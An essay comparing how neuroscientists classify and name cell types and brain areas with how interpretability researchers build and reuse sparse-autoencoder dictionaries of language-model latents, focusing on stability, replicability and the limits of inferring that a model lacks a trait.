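In 2005, specialists in cortical interneurons met in Petilla de Aragón, Spain, to agree on a common terminology, which they published in 2008. The Petilla terminology defines words for a neuron's features, including its shape, its molecules and its electrical behaviour. It distinguishes, for example, fast-spiking neurons from adapting ones, whose firing slows as a stimulus continues. Six firing patterns, five axon shapes and four molecular markers would allow 120 combinations, but the terminology doesn't specify which combinations make a type. Two laboratories could therefore describe a cell in identical words and still disagree about its type.

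*A community-based transcriptomics classification and nomenclature of neocortical cell types* (Yuste, Hawrylycz and colleagues, 2020) calls the terminology useful but says that it didn't give researchers a workable classification. Many early studies had described only dozens or hundreds of neurons, too few for a reliable list of types. Researchers also hadn't agreed on which criterion should take priority when shape, electrical behaviour, molecules, developmental origin or other features conflict.

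Laboratories took up the terminology unevenly. According to Mao and Staiger, they used different terms for the same kind of cell and often gave neurons of different shapes the same name. Gillespie, Tripathy and colleagues (2022), in *The Neuron Phenotype Ontology*, argue that a naming scheme requires knowing which properties are fundamental. Researchers have no measurement for cell types as basic as a DNA sequence is for genes, so each classification still depends on the technique used. But the database that Gillespie and colleagues built still uses Petilla's terms for electrical behaviour. These terms may have lasted because a word for a firing pattern stays correct when researchers revise the list of types.

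### A list of types that expects revision

Yuste and more than 70 other neuroscientists proposed to start again with gene expression. They wanted to use large sequencing datasets to build a core list of types, and other researchers would then add each type's shape, electrical behaviour and connections. They chose gene expression partly because sequencing could be done at large scale and because marker genes let researchers label or manipulate a chosen type in living tissue. They also argued that genes underlie a cell's other properties. They knew that neurons in one cluster can send their axons to different places, but thought that a common core would still be valuable.

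Yuste and colleagues took the human genome project as their model. Geneticists publish the reference genome in numbered versions, called builds, which changed a lot in the early years and have since become more stable. The group wanted a committee of experts to revise the list of cell types in the same way. Every cluster would get an identifier, but only robust and reproducible clusters would get an official name. Each new cell would get a probability of belonging to a type, so that the list could include both sharply distinct types and types that blend into one another.

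The analogy has a weakness, which they partly acknowledge. Successive genome builds can converge because there is a real DNA sequence to match. If some neurons vary continuously, there may be no best list of types to converge on. Version 5 could then differ from version 4 just because the committee had new members. Scheduled revisions make mistakes easier to correct, but they aren't guaranteed to converge.

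Miller, Gouwens and colleagues at the Allen Institute put part of the plan into practice in *Common cell type nomenclature for the mammalian brain* (2020). They give every classification an identifier that contains its date, and every group of cells within it a number. For example, CS201912131_40 is group 40 in the first classification registered on 13 December 2019. If a later team clusters the cells again, its groups get new identifiers, so readers can still work out which groups an old paper refers to. Miller, Gouwens and colleagues call the clusters "provisional cell types".

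Names are separate from identifiers, and a group can have several names. The next table shows four entries for a rare inhibitory neuron with an unusually long axon.

| Identifier | Species and data | Name in the original study | Shared name |
|---|---|---|---|
| CS201912131_40 | Human, gene expression | Inh L1-6 SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
| CS201912132_1 | Marmoset, gene expression | Inh SST NPY | Sst Chodl |
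| CS202002013_28 | Mouse, gene expression | Sst Chodl | Sst Chodl |
| CS202002272_12 | Human, DNA methylation | Inh L1-5 SST AHR | None |

The last group has no shared name because it matches several types, including Sst Chodl. Instead, its entry lists the gene-expression clusters it covers. The system can therefore record that two classifications don't match one to one, which a list of synonyms would hide.

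A shared name can also mislead. When Miller and colleagues applied the system to turtles, they named some inhibitory neurons PVALB because these cells correspond to mammalian PVALB neurons. The mammalian neurons are named after a gene that the turtle neurons don't express. The turtle neurons' name is based on a judgement about evolutionary origin, but a reader could easily think it was based on measured expression of the gene.

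Gillespie and colleagues addressed the naming problem with an ontology, a vocabulary in which software can follow the relations between terms. It defines a neuron type as a collection of properties, each with a standard identifier. One laboratory may identify somatostatin neurons by the gene, another by the protein, and a third by using mice engineered so that these cells glow. A search for somatostatin neurons finds all three entries, but each still states its method, which matters because the methods may not pick out exactly the same cells. *Brain Data Standards* (Tan, Kir and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for building ontologies of cell types from data.

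### Placing new cells in an atlas

The US BRAIN Initiative, a government research programme, funded much of the work behind the current atlases. By 2025, these atlases listed more than 5,000 cell types in the mouse brain and more than 3,000 in the human brain. A researcher with new data can upload the table of counts to MapMyCells, a free Allen Institute tool, and get labels for each cell at several levels of detail.

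Such tools usually attach a confidence score to each label. *Comparative cellular analysis of motor cortex in human, marmoset and mouse* describes one way to calculate it. Software computes the average gene expression of each type in the atlas and gives a new cell the label of the type with the nearest average. It repeats this 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the marker genes. If the cell gets the same label in 86 of the 100 runs, the score is 86.

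This score measures how clearly one label beats the others, not how well that label fits the cell. If a cell's type is missing from the atlas, its gene expression might have a correlation of 0.4 with type B and 0.1 with every other type. Nearly every run would choose B, so the score would be close to 100, just as it would be for a typical B cell with a correlation of 0.95. The researcher has to look at the correlation too to notice that the type is missing.

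Researchers often discard labels with low scores. *CellNiche represents cellular microenvironments in atlas-scale spatial omics data with contrastive learning* combined four mouse brain atlases by applying the labels that two of them already shared to the other two. It kept a relabelled cell only if its score was above 0.5. Such a filter removes many errors, but it also tends to remove cells that lie between two types, so the remaining cells can look more neatly divided than the cells in the tissue are.

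*Genome-scale functional mapping of the mammalian whole brain with in vivo Perturb-seq* checked MapMyCells against tissue from known locations. The researchers dissected five regions of the mouse brain, sequenced each separately and used the tool to label the cells. The labels mostly matched the region the cells came from. This shows that the tool rarely confuses, for example, the cerebellum with the cortex, but it doesn't show whether the tool can distinguish neighbouring clusters within one region.

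Users can avoid the least reliable labels by choosing a coarser level. *Cortical GABAergic Neuron Dysregulation in Schizophrenia Is Age Dependent* uses 19 broad types from an Allen Institute dataset to avoid splitting cells too finely. Other users compare several references. *A unified rodent atlas reveals the cellular complexity and evolutionary divergence*, a study of part of the brainstem, maps mouse cells to five references, each with its own names. When the references gave conflicting labels or none, the researchers marked the cell "unknown", then chose a label using marker genes from the literature.

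Researchers also need to translate between atlases. Miller, Travaglini and colleagues built tables that show where the cells of an older type fall in a newer atlas. The cells of one type from the mouse cortex, 059_L6 IT CTX Osr1, are spread over several clusters in the whole-brain atlas. A researcher can therefore apply a finding about the old type only to those clusters as a group, without knowing which of them was responsible.

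### Atlases that inherit earlier atlases

Recent atlases combine many studies. In *A consensus atlas of human brain development defines cell type-specific maturation trajectories*, Venkatesan, Nano and colleagues (2026) reprocessed nine datasets with about 2.2 million cells from 156 donors, from the sixth week of pregnancy to adulthood. They labelled each cell with whichever existing set of marker genes was most active in it, rather than clustering the cells to find types. The marker sets came from an adult atlas and earlier studies of the developing brain, and the labelling gave 35 types.

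They then published a replicability score for each type. When they compared a type with all other cells, the AUROC averaged 0.78. When they compared it only with its closest relative, the average fell to 0.61, about the same as for the thousands of fine clusters in the two mouse atlases. The lower score is less worrying here because the datasets cover very different ages, and young neurons of different types resemble one another. Vascular and immune cells scored much higher, averaging 0.96 against all other cells. Users can see from these scores which labels to trust, but some of the agreement may come from the labelling, because cells with the same label were bound to share active marker genes.

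The positions of cells gave more independent support for the types. Venkatesan and colleagues matched their types to cells in slices of developing cortex from another study. Deep-layer neurons appeared first and upper-layer neurons later, as anatomists had long known.

A new atlas often starts with labels from an old one. *Cross-species consensus atlas of the primate basal ganglia*, which covers a group of structures deep in the brain, used MapMyCells to transfer existing labels to new cells, removed the low-confidence assignments and used the rest to refine its own labels. This saves work and keeps names consistent. But if the old and new atlases then agree on a cell type, part of that agreement comes from the reused labels, so counting it as an independent replication overstates the evidence.

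Datasets can also inherit mistakes, such as the mislabelling of the mouse Pax6 neurons. When Venkatesan and colleagues compared human and mouse types in 2026, they had to leave out Pax6 because the mouse dataset had no such label. Finding the mistake doesn't correct the datasets that already contain it. The main drawback of a shared atlas is that it becomes harder to change as more laboratories use it, even when everyone agrees that part of it is wrong.

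### Old borders on new brains

Brodmann's map survived for decades as a convention. In 1988, Jean Talairach and Pierre Tournoux published an atlas of a single brain, with coordinates for any position in it. They marked Brodmann's areas on this brain by comparing its folds with his drawings, without looking for the borders under a microscope. Brain-imaging researchers adopted the coordinates, and software later converted them into Brodmann numbers. Researchers could then report activity in "area 46" although nobody had identified its borders under a microscope in the volunteers or in the reference brain.

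Most Brodmann numbers in imaging papers thus became just names for locations, as Bailey and von Bonin had suspected of "area 9". These names were useful because they let readers find results from roughly the same part of the brain. Problems arose when readers took "area 46" to mean a particular arrangement of cells.

The old maps are still available. Lawrence, Bridgeford and colleagues (2021), in *Standardizing human brain parcellations*, collected 46 human brain atlases in one format, including Brodmann's and Talairach's. Each comes with a file that gives its source, its original coordinates, and the size and centre of every region. Conversion to the common format removed at least one small region from 17 of the 46 atlases. The Talairach atlas had 1,105 regions at a resolution of 1 millimetre but only 744 at 4 millimetres. The files record the missing regions.

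Glasser and colleagues issued their 2016 map as version 1.0 to avoid repeating what happened with Brodmann's map. With a version number, users know to expect corrections and can state exactly which borders they used. But a version number does little unless someone produces the next version and people switch to it. Software released in 2025 for comparing brain maps still offers the 2016 areas.

Probabilistic maps address a different problem, which is that areas vary in position from person to person. Researchers map an area in $N$ brains, align the brains and calculate for each point $x$

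$$p(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[x\in A_i\right]$$

where $A_i$ is the area in brain $i$. If the area covers a point in seven of ten brains, the probability there is 0.7. The best-known map of this kind, Julich-Brain, uses microscope sections from about ten donated brains per area and a statistical test for the borders. Ten brains give only a rough estimate. If an area really covers a point in half of all people, a sample of ten will typically be off by about 0.16.

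Many users want a single label for each point, so probabilistic atlases also come with maps of the most probable area. These maps discard much of the information. At a point where three areas have probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the map shows the first, although 60% of people have a different area there. The probabilities also can't be used to separate variation between people from mapping errors, since both make an area appear more spread out.

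### Comparing a result with many atlases

The group behind the 2023 naming survey of brain networks had hoped to lay the groundwork for a universal list. After months of discussion, Uddin and colleagues could not agree on one. They had no settled answer to how finely to divide networks or how to treat differences between people and tasks, and most existing maps ignored structures below the cortex. They agreed on rules for reporting results instead:

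- Don't assume that regions that become active together in a task form a network.
- Don't name a pattern only after one mental function, as in "pain network".
- Compare new results with one or more published maps, and say which.
- Say how the people studied differ from those used to make the map.
- Consider adding an anatomical name.
- Follow existing guidelines for reporting connectivity.

The advice on names is meant to reduce confusion. Uddin and colleagues list six names for networks in roughly the same part of the frontal and parietal lobes, including "central executive", "multiple-demand" and "cognitive control". Each name suggests a theory of what the network does, so researchers who reject that theory tend to invent another name.

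Several members of the group then helped build software for the third rule. *A network correspondence toolbox for quantitative evaluation of novel neuroimaging results* (Kong, Spreng and colleagues, 2025) describes the toolbox, which lets users compare a new brain map with many atlases at once. It calculates the Dice overlap between the new map and every network in the chosen atlases, then compares these scores with those from 1,000 random rotations.

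Four atlases contain a "salience" network, but the toolbox shows that the four lie in largely different places. Conversely, different atlases call a similar set of regions for controlling attention and behaviour "frontoparietal", "control" or "central executive". Someone who combined studies by network name would wrongly merge findings about the salience networks and wrongly separate findings about the control regions.

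Kong and colleagues also tested a map of the regions that respond when people judge social interactions. It overlapped significantly with "language" and "context" networks in one atlas and with a "ventral attention" network in another. A researcher who used only the first atlas might have written that the task activates the language network. Researchers can see this disagreement by using the toolbox, and Kong and colleagues advise great caution about giving this map any network name.

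Comparing a new map with every atlas creates its own problems. The 16 atlases the group studied contain 230 networks, so at the usual significance threshold of 0.05, an unrelated map would match 11 or 12 of them by chance unless the user corrects for the number of tests. Dice scores also depend on how finely an atlas divides the cortex. If a new map covers exactly half of a network in one atlas, the score is 0.67, but if another atlas treats that half as a separate network, the score there is 1. And some atlases come from the same laboratory or the same scans, so five matches may amount to only two independent ones. The group therefore recommends using atlases from different laboratories.

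Kong and colleagues grouped the 230 networks into 15 clusters, but they insist that these are not a new consensus atlas. This disclaimer was probably wise, because people would otherwise have started using the clusters as units, even though 15 is just the average number of networks per atlas.

### Shared dictionaries for language models

Interpretability researchers have begun to share their units too. In 2024, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs for the Gemma 2 language models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. Together they have more than 30 million latents. Training them took over a fifth as much computation as training GPT-3, and few university groups have access to that much. The same year, another team released Llama Scope, with 256 SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B.

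Neuronpedia, a website started by Johnny Lin, has a page for each latent in many such SAEs. A page typically shows the texts on which the latent is most active, a label written by a language model, and the words the latent makes more likely. The page's address contains the model, the SAE and the latent's number, so researchers can be sure they mean the same latent. Before such collections, a paper about "a latent for French" was hard to follow up unless its authors had published their SAE.

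People can use these collections like an atlas, but they don't represent a consensus, because each dictionary generally comes from one training run. It is as if every neuroscientist had agreed to use one laboratory's clustering without checking whether another laboratory would get the same clusters.

| Device | Problem it addresses | What shared SAE collections have |
|---|---|---|
| Stable identifiers | Numbers and names change when someone repeats the analysis | Yes: model, SAE and latent number |
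| Versions | Users need to know which units a paper used | New releases, but no standard record of which old latents became which new ones |
| Confidence in a label | Some labels fit badly | Scores for some automatic labels |
| Replicability of a unit | Some units appear in only one run | Rarely published with the dictionary |
| Translation | The same unit has different names or numbers | Matching methods, but no standard tables |

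A confidence score is useful when matching a new cell to an atlas, because the cell may fit poorly. There is little need for such a score with a saved SAE, which always turns the same activation into the same code. Its users need to know whether a latent would still exist if someone trained the SAE again. Gerasimov and colleagues' reappearance probability measures this, and a browser could show it beside the label. Calculating it would take a lot of compute, since it requires training many SAEs on every layer.

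*Position* calls for researchers to report consistency scores routinely, broken down by how often latents are active, and to develop standard tests with known features. Its results also suggest that researchers could copy many labels from one dictionary to another if they first check that the latents' directions match. The researchers matched latents from two training runs and had a language model rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs whose directions had a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, while those with a cosine of about 0.1 averaged 1.7. About 83% of the matched pairs were in the first group, but the model rated only 20 pairs from each group.

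Some researchers object that strict standards could discourage exploration, and that the field will settle on better methods anyway. *Position* accepts a single run for exploration but calls for more evidence for claims about safety or causes. Requiring a consistency score could also encourage researchers to use smaller dictionaries, which can raise consistency but may miss rare features that matter. Researchers therefore need to report the number of active latents and the reconstruction error alongside the score.

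Training an ensemble of SAEs is another way to avoid relying on one run. In 2025, Soham Gadgil, Chris Lin and Su-In Lee proposed two kinds of ensemble. In bagging, researchers train several SAEs from different seeds and average their reconstructions. In boosting, they train the SAEs one after another, each on the error the earlier ones left. Both improved reconstruction, and Gadgil and colleagues also reported more varied and more stable features.

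Some of an ensemble's gain in stability comes from its size alone. If a latent appears in 30% of training runs, the chance that an ensemble of eight SAEs contains it is $1-0.7^8$, or 94%. Two ensembles will therefore usually share the latent, even though the individual runs are no more reliable. Eight SAEs with 64 active latents each also produce a code with 512 active latents, many of them near-duplicates. An ensemble can find latents that one run would miss, but users of a reference list would also need to know how many of the SAEs contain each latent. Gerasimov and colleagues used this count to build their pooled dictionary.

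The drawbacks of brain atlases apply here too. A researcher who wants ready-made latents has a good reason to study Gemma 2 even when a newer model would suit the question better. A browser page also makes it easy for readers to treat an automatic label as a discovery about the model, much as imaging researchers treated Brodmann numbers as discoveries about cells.

### From one model to the next

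Whether a dictionary works on another model depends on how the two models are related. SAEs trained on the original model often still work on a fine-tuned version of it. Users can check this by measuring the reconstruction error on the new activations, though a low error doesn't guarantee that each latent still has the same role.

A dictionary trained on one model doesn't carry over to another model trained from scratch. Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 numbers and Gemma 3 4B's have 2,560, so an SAE trained on the first model can't take the second model's activations as input. Even if the lengths matched, the two models' coordinates would not correspond. Google DeepMind therefore trained a new collection, Gemma Scope 2, for the Gemma 3 models and released it in December 2025.

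The labels and example texts could still be useful. In 2024, Michael Lan and colleagues matched latents across language models by their activity and found that the relations among latents in one model were similar to those among their matches in another. With enough matches, someone could build a translation table like the ones for cell atlases.

Suppose an old latent is active on 100 passages, and a new one is active on 90 of those and 10 others. Their Dice overlap is 0.9, so the new latent could reasonably take the old label, marked as provisional. If two new latents are each active on a different half of the 100 passages, each scores 0.67, and the table should record a split. If no new latent matches, either the new model doesn't represent the property as the old one did, or the new SAE missed it. Training more SAEs on the new model would help distinguish these two cases.

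## Where the comparison between brains and networks fails

Researchers who match latents across models treat them much like cell types that recur in different animals. Interpretability researchers have drawn such parallels for years, and some lessons from neuroscience apply to networks. Other lessons are weaker, stronger or reversed for networks, because researchers in the two fields classify different kinds of things and can test their classifications in different ways.

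### What interpretability researchers have borrowed

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the smallest units of a network's representations and compare them to cells, the basic units of living things. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) draws on the history of neuroscience instead. Neuroscientists moved from studying single neurons to studying populations once they could record many cells at once, but better recording tools didn't automatically lead to better understanding. They learned that different wiring can perform the same function, and that they could decode information from parts of the brain that might not use it.

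In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) turn similar lessons into principles, one of which is to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, researchers left out the individually selective neurons and could still read information about a task from the combined activity of the remaining neurons. They would have missed this if they had looked only at single neurons. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to keep checking which level of description stays the same across conditions. One of their examples is the unstable latents that span reproducible subspaces.

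One objection is that neuroscience may have little to offer, and that borrowing from it can mean repeating its mistakes. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, argues that neuroscientists have little evidence that their tools work, and proposes testing them on artificial networks. For example, neuroscientists long assumed that a neuron's selectivity shows how important it is. In artificial networks, selectivity turned out to matter much less than they had assumed, and strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance.

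Another objection is that artificial neurons are far simpler than real ones. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* points out that a real neuron has complex chemistry and distinct functional parts, while an artificial one adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function. This is a good reason not to assume brains and networks compute the same way, but it matters less for lessons about classification, because a clustering algorithm needs a null model whether it sorts real neurons or artificial ones.

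### Cells exist before anyone sorts them

Neuroscientists can point to a neuron before deciding its type, and can still tell which cell it is if a new atlas gives it another label. A latent exists only as part of a particular SAE, and a retrained SAE may have no matching latent. So the test in which 42 experts classified the same cells has no exact counterpart for latents from different SAEs.

Lessons about naming therefore apply less to latents than to cell types, while lessons about replicability apply more. Two experts who disagree about a cell's type can examine the same cell, but two researchers with different SAEs must first show that they have found the same latent. They can test this by comparing when their latents are active, because they share the network's activations, which exist whether or not anyone trains an SAE.

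Artificial neurons correspond more closely to cells. Bereska and Gavves explain that a network usually applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which distinguishes neurons from other directions in activation space. Researchers can therefore list the neurons without first choosing a decomposition.

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for matching neurons in five GPT-2 networks trained from different random starting weights. They correlated each neuron's activity over 100 million tokens with that of every neuron in the other networks, and kept the best match in each. Because the best of nearly 100,000 correlations can be high by chance, they subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other network. They called a neuron universal if the average difference was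 above 0.5. In the medium-sized version of GPT-2, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in the small version.

These shares are much smaller than the 30% of latents that two large SAEs had in common, but those SAEs were trained on the same network. The test is also stricter than the ones neuroscientists apply to cell types. Neuroscientists don't expect a particular cortical neuron in one mouse to have a counterpart in another, only that both mice have neurons of the same type.

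Gurnee and colleagues sorted the universal neurons into a small number of families, which are the nearest thing to cell types in a network. Some neurons respond to a single letter and to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to a token's position in the text, and one neuron makes the model less likely to write a year between 1700 and 2050. Like cells, neurons exist however researchers sort them, but most don't belong to any of these families, and many respond to several unrelated concepts. Latents are easier to interpret, but they depend on the SAE.

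### Latents overlap

Each cell belongs to one cluster and each point on the cortex to one area, so neuroscientists can compare two classifications by counting the pairs of cells or points on which they agree. The classifications agree on a pair if both put its members in the same group or both put them in different groups.

This method fails for latents. Suppose we put two tokens in the same group if at least one latent is active on both, and each SAE has ten latents that are each active on half of all tokens, independently of one another. About 94% of token pairs then share at least one of these latents. Two SAEs with unrelated latents would agree on about 89% of pairs, because both would put almost every pair in the same group.

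Tests of single latents, such as matching them by direction, carry over better. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, measure containment, the share of one latent's active tokens on which another latent is active too:

$$C(u,v)=\frac{|T_u\cap T_v|}{|T_u|}$$

Here $T_u$ and $T_v$ are the sets of tokens on which latents $u$ and $v$ are active. If $u$ is active on 50 tokens, $v$ is active on 1,000, and both are active on 40, then $C(u,v)$ is 0.8 and $C(v,u)$ is 0.04. The Dice overlap would be only about 0.08, which doesn't show that $u$ is mostly a special case of $v$.

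Clustering also gives every cell a label, even if it's a bad one, whereas an SAE leaves part of each activation unexplained. So even a complete list of the SAE's latents doesn't fully describe the network.

### Whether training can stand in for development

Biologists can partly justify a cell type by its history. Related species inherit the gene-regulation programs that guide how neurons develop, so biologists can ask whether a mouse neuron and a human neuron descend from the same ancestral type. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that conventional artificial networks lack true inheritance and the constraints that development puts on a brain. Two GPT-2 networks trained from different random weights have no common ancestor, so any features they share are more like the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately. Fine-tuned models are an exception, because they inherit the original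 model's weights.

Features may still have a history within one network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that interpretability researchers have mostly described what trained networks have learned, and have done less to explain how and why it forms. Studying how features form requires deciding whether latents from different points in training represent the same feature. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, warn that matching separately trained SAEs is error-prone, since even different seeds give partly different latents. Suppose a feature exists throughout training, and SAEs trained at six points each have an independent 75% chance of finding it. All six will find it only 18% of the time. Otherwise, the feature will seem to appear late, vanish early or come and go.

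Crosscoders avoid the matching by learning one dictionary for all the snapshots of a model. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of two Pythia models. Some latents were already present in the random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these lasted for over 60% of the snapshots. This is close to the maximum possible, since about a third of the snapshots came before step 1,000. Latents that respond to the previous token mostly formed by step 5,000, while latents that detect repeated sequences usually formed after step 10,000. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) also sorts latents by whether they emerge, persist or vanish, using their effects at snapshots where the model changes abruptly.

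Around step 1,000, most latents' directions also turned sharply, ending up nearly at right angles to their old ones. A researcher who matched latents by direction would conclude that new latents had replaced nearly all the old ones. Ge and colleagues could treat them as the same latents because their crosscoder links latents by when they are active.

Stecher and colleagues trained separate SAEs on snapshots from seven points in training and matched latents across them by their activity. Latents appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. About 50 latents in each of two Pythia models were stable in at least four of the six snapshots after the start. The researchers then switched off groups of about 50 latents and measured the rise in the model's prediction error in nats.

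| Latents switched off | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| At the same level of the hierarchy, but not persistent | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Narrow | −0.01 | 0.24 |

Persistent latents mattered most in both models, though the uncertainty ranges of the top two rows overlap for the smaller model. This could mean that a feature's history contains information that its final state doesn't. But a latent that can be matched across several separate SAEs is also easy to find with an SAE, and Gerasimov and colleagues had already found, without using training history, that such latents matter more in GPT-2. Training several SAEs at each point would help separate the two explanations.

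The persistent latents also don't make a very satisfying list of basic concepts. In the smaller model, switching off the 32 with clear labels had almost no effect. Nearly all the damage came from switching off the other 19, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) borrows directly from developmental biology. The researchers treat tokens in context as cells and describe each by how the model's 16 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) are involved in predicting it. They then plot the tokens on a two-dimensional map, as biologists do with gene expression data. During training, a long "body" forms on the map, with separate regions for numbers, word endings and other kinds of token. Four small models with different starting weights and data orders developed similar bodies,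 which suggests that development can follow a regular course without inheritance. The map doesn't show that these kinds of token are the model's own units, because the researchers defined them beforehand.

A feature's date of birth also depends on how researchers measure it. After "The keys to the cabinet", an early version of Pythia-1B ranked "is" above "are". When He and colleagues combined the same activation with the output weights from the end of training, "are" ranked higher. The activation already contained the information needed to choose the correct verb, but the early output weights could not yet use it properly. For now, training history is more useful as one measurement to compare with others than as the basis for deciding which features are real.

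### Cheaper tests and fewer excuses

Neuroscientists can now record up to a million neurons at once in a mouse, according to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*. Researchers with a network's weights can record every activation, replace the activity for one token with that for another, and delete or swap whole layers. Rerunning the same text gives essentially the same activations, so they don't need the correction for measurement noise that helps neuroscientists explain disagreements between a neuron's genes and its electrical behaviour.

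Independent runs and null models are easier to produce for networks than for brains, which strengthens the lesson that researchers should use them to check their units. A second atlas of the mouse brain needed another team and millions of cell nuclei, while a second SAE on a small model needs only a new seed and more computing time. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs. Researchers can also replace a network's weights with random numbers, a control that has no equivalent in a living brain.

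Instability is also harder to excuse in artificial networks. Lindsay notes that neuroscientists often explain puzzling results by factors they didn't control, such as input from an unrecorded brain region or a change in the animal's state. When two SAEs disagree about the same network, unrecorded inputs or changes in the network can't explain the disagreement. A laboratory may not be able to afford repeated runs on every layer of a very large model, but it could usually repeat a few.

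Some experiments are hard to interpret even with full access. Hu and colleagues describe how suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once. But the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region, so the immediate effect exaggerates how much singing depends on it. Switching off an attention head in a network can cause the opposite error, because later parts sometimes compensate immediately, which makes the head look less important than it was.

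### Models that don't last

A mouse brain atlas from 2023 will still describe mice in 2040, but a dictionary for a language model loses much of its value when researchers move on to the next model, often within months. Suppose a dictionary takes 30 units of computing to build and saves 1 unit for each project that reuses it. With two projects a month, it would take 15 months to save as much computing as it used. A more reliable version pooled from eight runs would take 240 units to build and ten years to save that much, unless its reliability made it much more useful.

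This comes close to reversing the lesson about consensus atlases. If a model will soon be replaced, standardizing the tests makes more sense than standardizing the list of units, because the tests can be reused on the next model. A carefully checked atlas could still be worth the effort for a model that researchers keep using as a standard subject, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still use for many of their most thorough experiments.

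Researchers can also reuse a dictionary on later versions of the same model. *From Weights to Features* (2026) freezes an SAE trained on the original model and measures how each latent's activity changes as training continues. The frozen SAE is a convenient fixed reference, but it may have no latent for something the model learns later. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead uses a crosscoder, which provides one dictionary for both an original model and its fine-tuned version. With either approach, researchers still need a new dictionary when the next model is trained from scratch.

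### Which uses tolerate unstable latents

Someone who steers a model needs only one saved latent that changes the output reliably and without serious side effects, even if another SAE lacks that latent. Jedryszek and Crook found that steering succeeded in 13.0% of attempts with their more replicable SAE, compared with 6.3% for an ordinary one. But they steered only with latents that had a valid description, and 115 of the 300 they sampled from the more replicable SAE had none. If we count those as failures, the more replicable SAE's success rate falls to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. Making latents more stable may therefore do little to improve steering.

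Detecting a known concept is similar. If a latent is meant to flag requests for malware, researchers can test it on labelled examples and compare it with an ordinary probe. They need to keep the same SAE, because retraining may remove the detector or change which cases it misses. A detector only has to predict which requests are for malware, so it doesn't need the causal evidence that Joshi and colleagues require for stronger claims.

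Instability matters more when researchers trace a circuit, the set of parts that together produce some behaviour. If a circuit contains ten latents and each has an independent 75% chance of reappearing under a new seed, the chance that all ten reappear is only 6%. The explanation may still hold, since Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while its parts change. Researchers should therefore check whether circuits from two dictionaries predict the same effects of altering the network, not just whether they contain the same latents.

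An experiment on mice shows how to look for backups. While a mouse waits to move, neurons on both sides of its frontal cortex carry the plan for the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered afterwards. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the waiting period ended. Evidently, each side could maintain the plan and help restore the other. Someone tracing a circuit in a neural network can likewise switch off latents together to check whether they back each other up.

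Instability matters most when researchers claim that a model lacks a dangerous trait. One good latent can show that a trait is present, but to infer its absence from a list of latents, researchers need a complete list with accurate labels. A latent for the trait may appear in only some training runs, or in none if the training text never brought the trait out, in which case more seeds won't help. Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees built on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

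Finding nothing is still weak evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has the trait, and that a search through an SAE would reveal it 60% of the time if it were there and never raise a false alarm. An empty search lowers the chance to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.4}{0.1\times0.4+0.9}\approx 4.3\%$$

The result depends heavily on the 60% figure, which researchers can't get from the dictionary. They could estimate it by training similar traits into copies of the model and counting how often the search finds them. But a deliberately planted trait may be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training, so the real figure could be lower.
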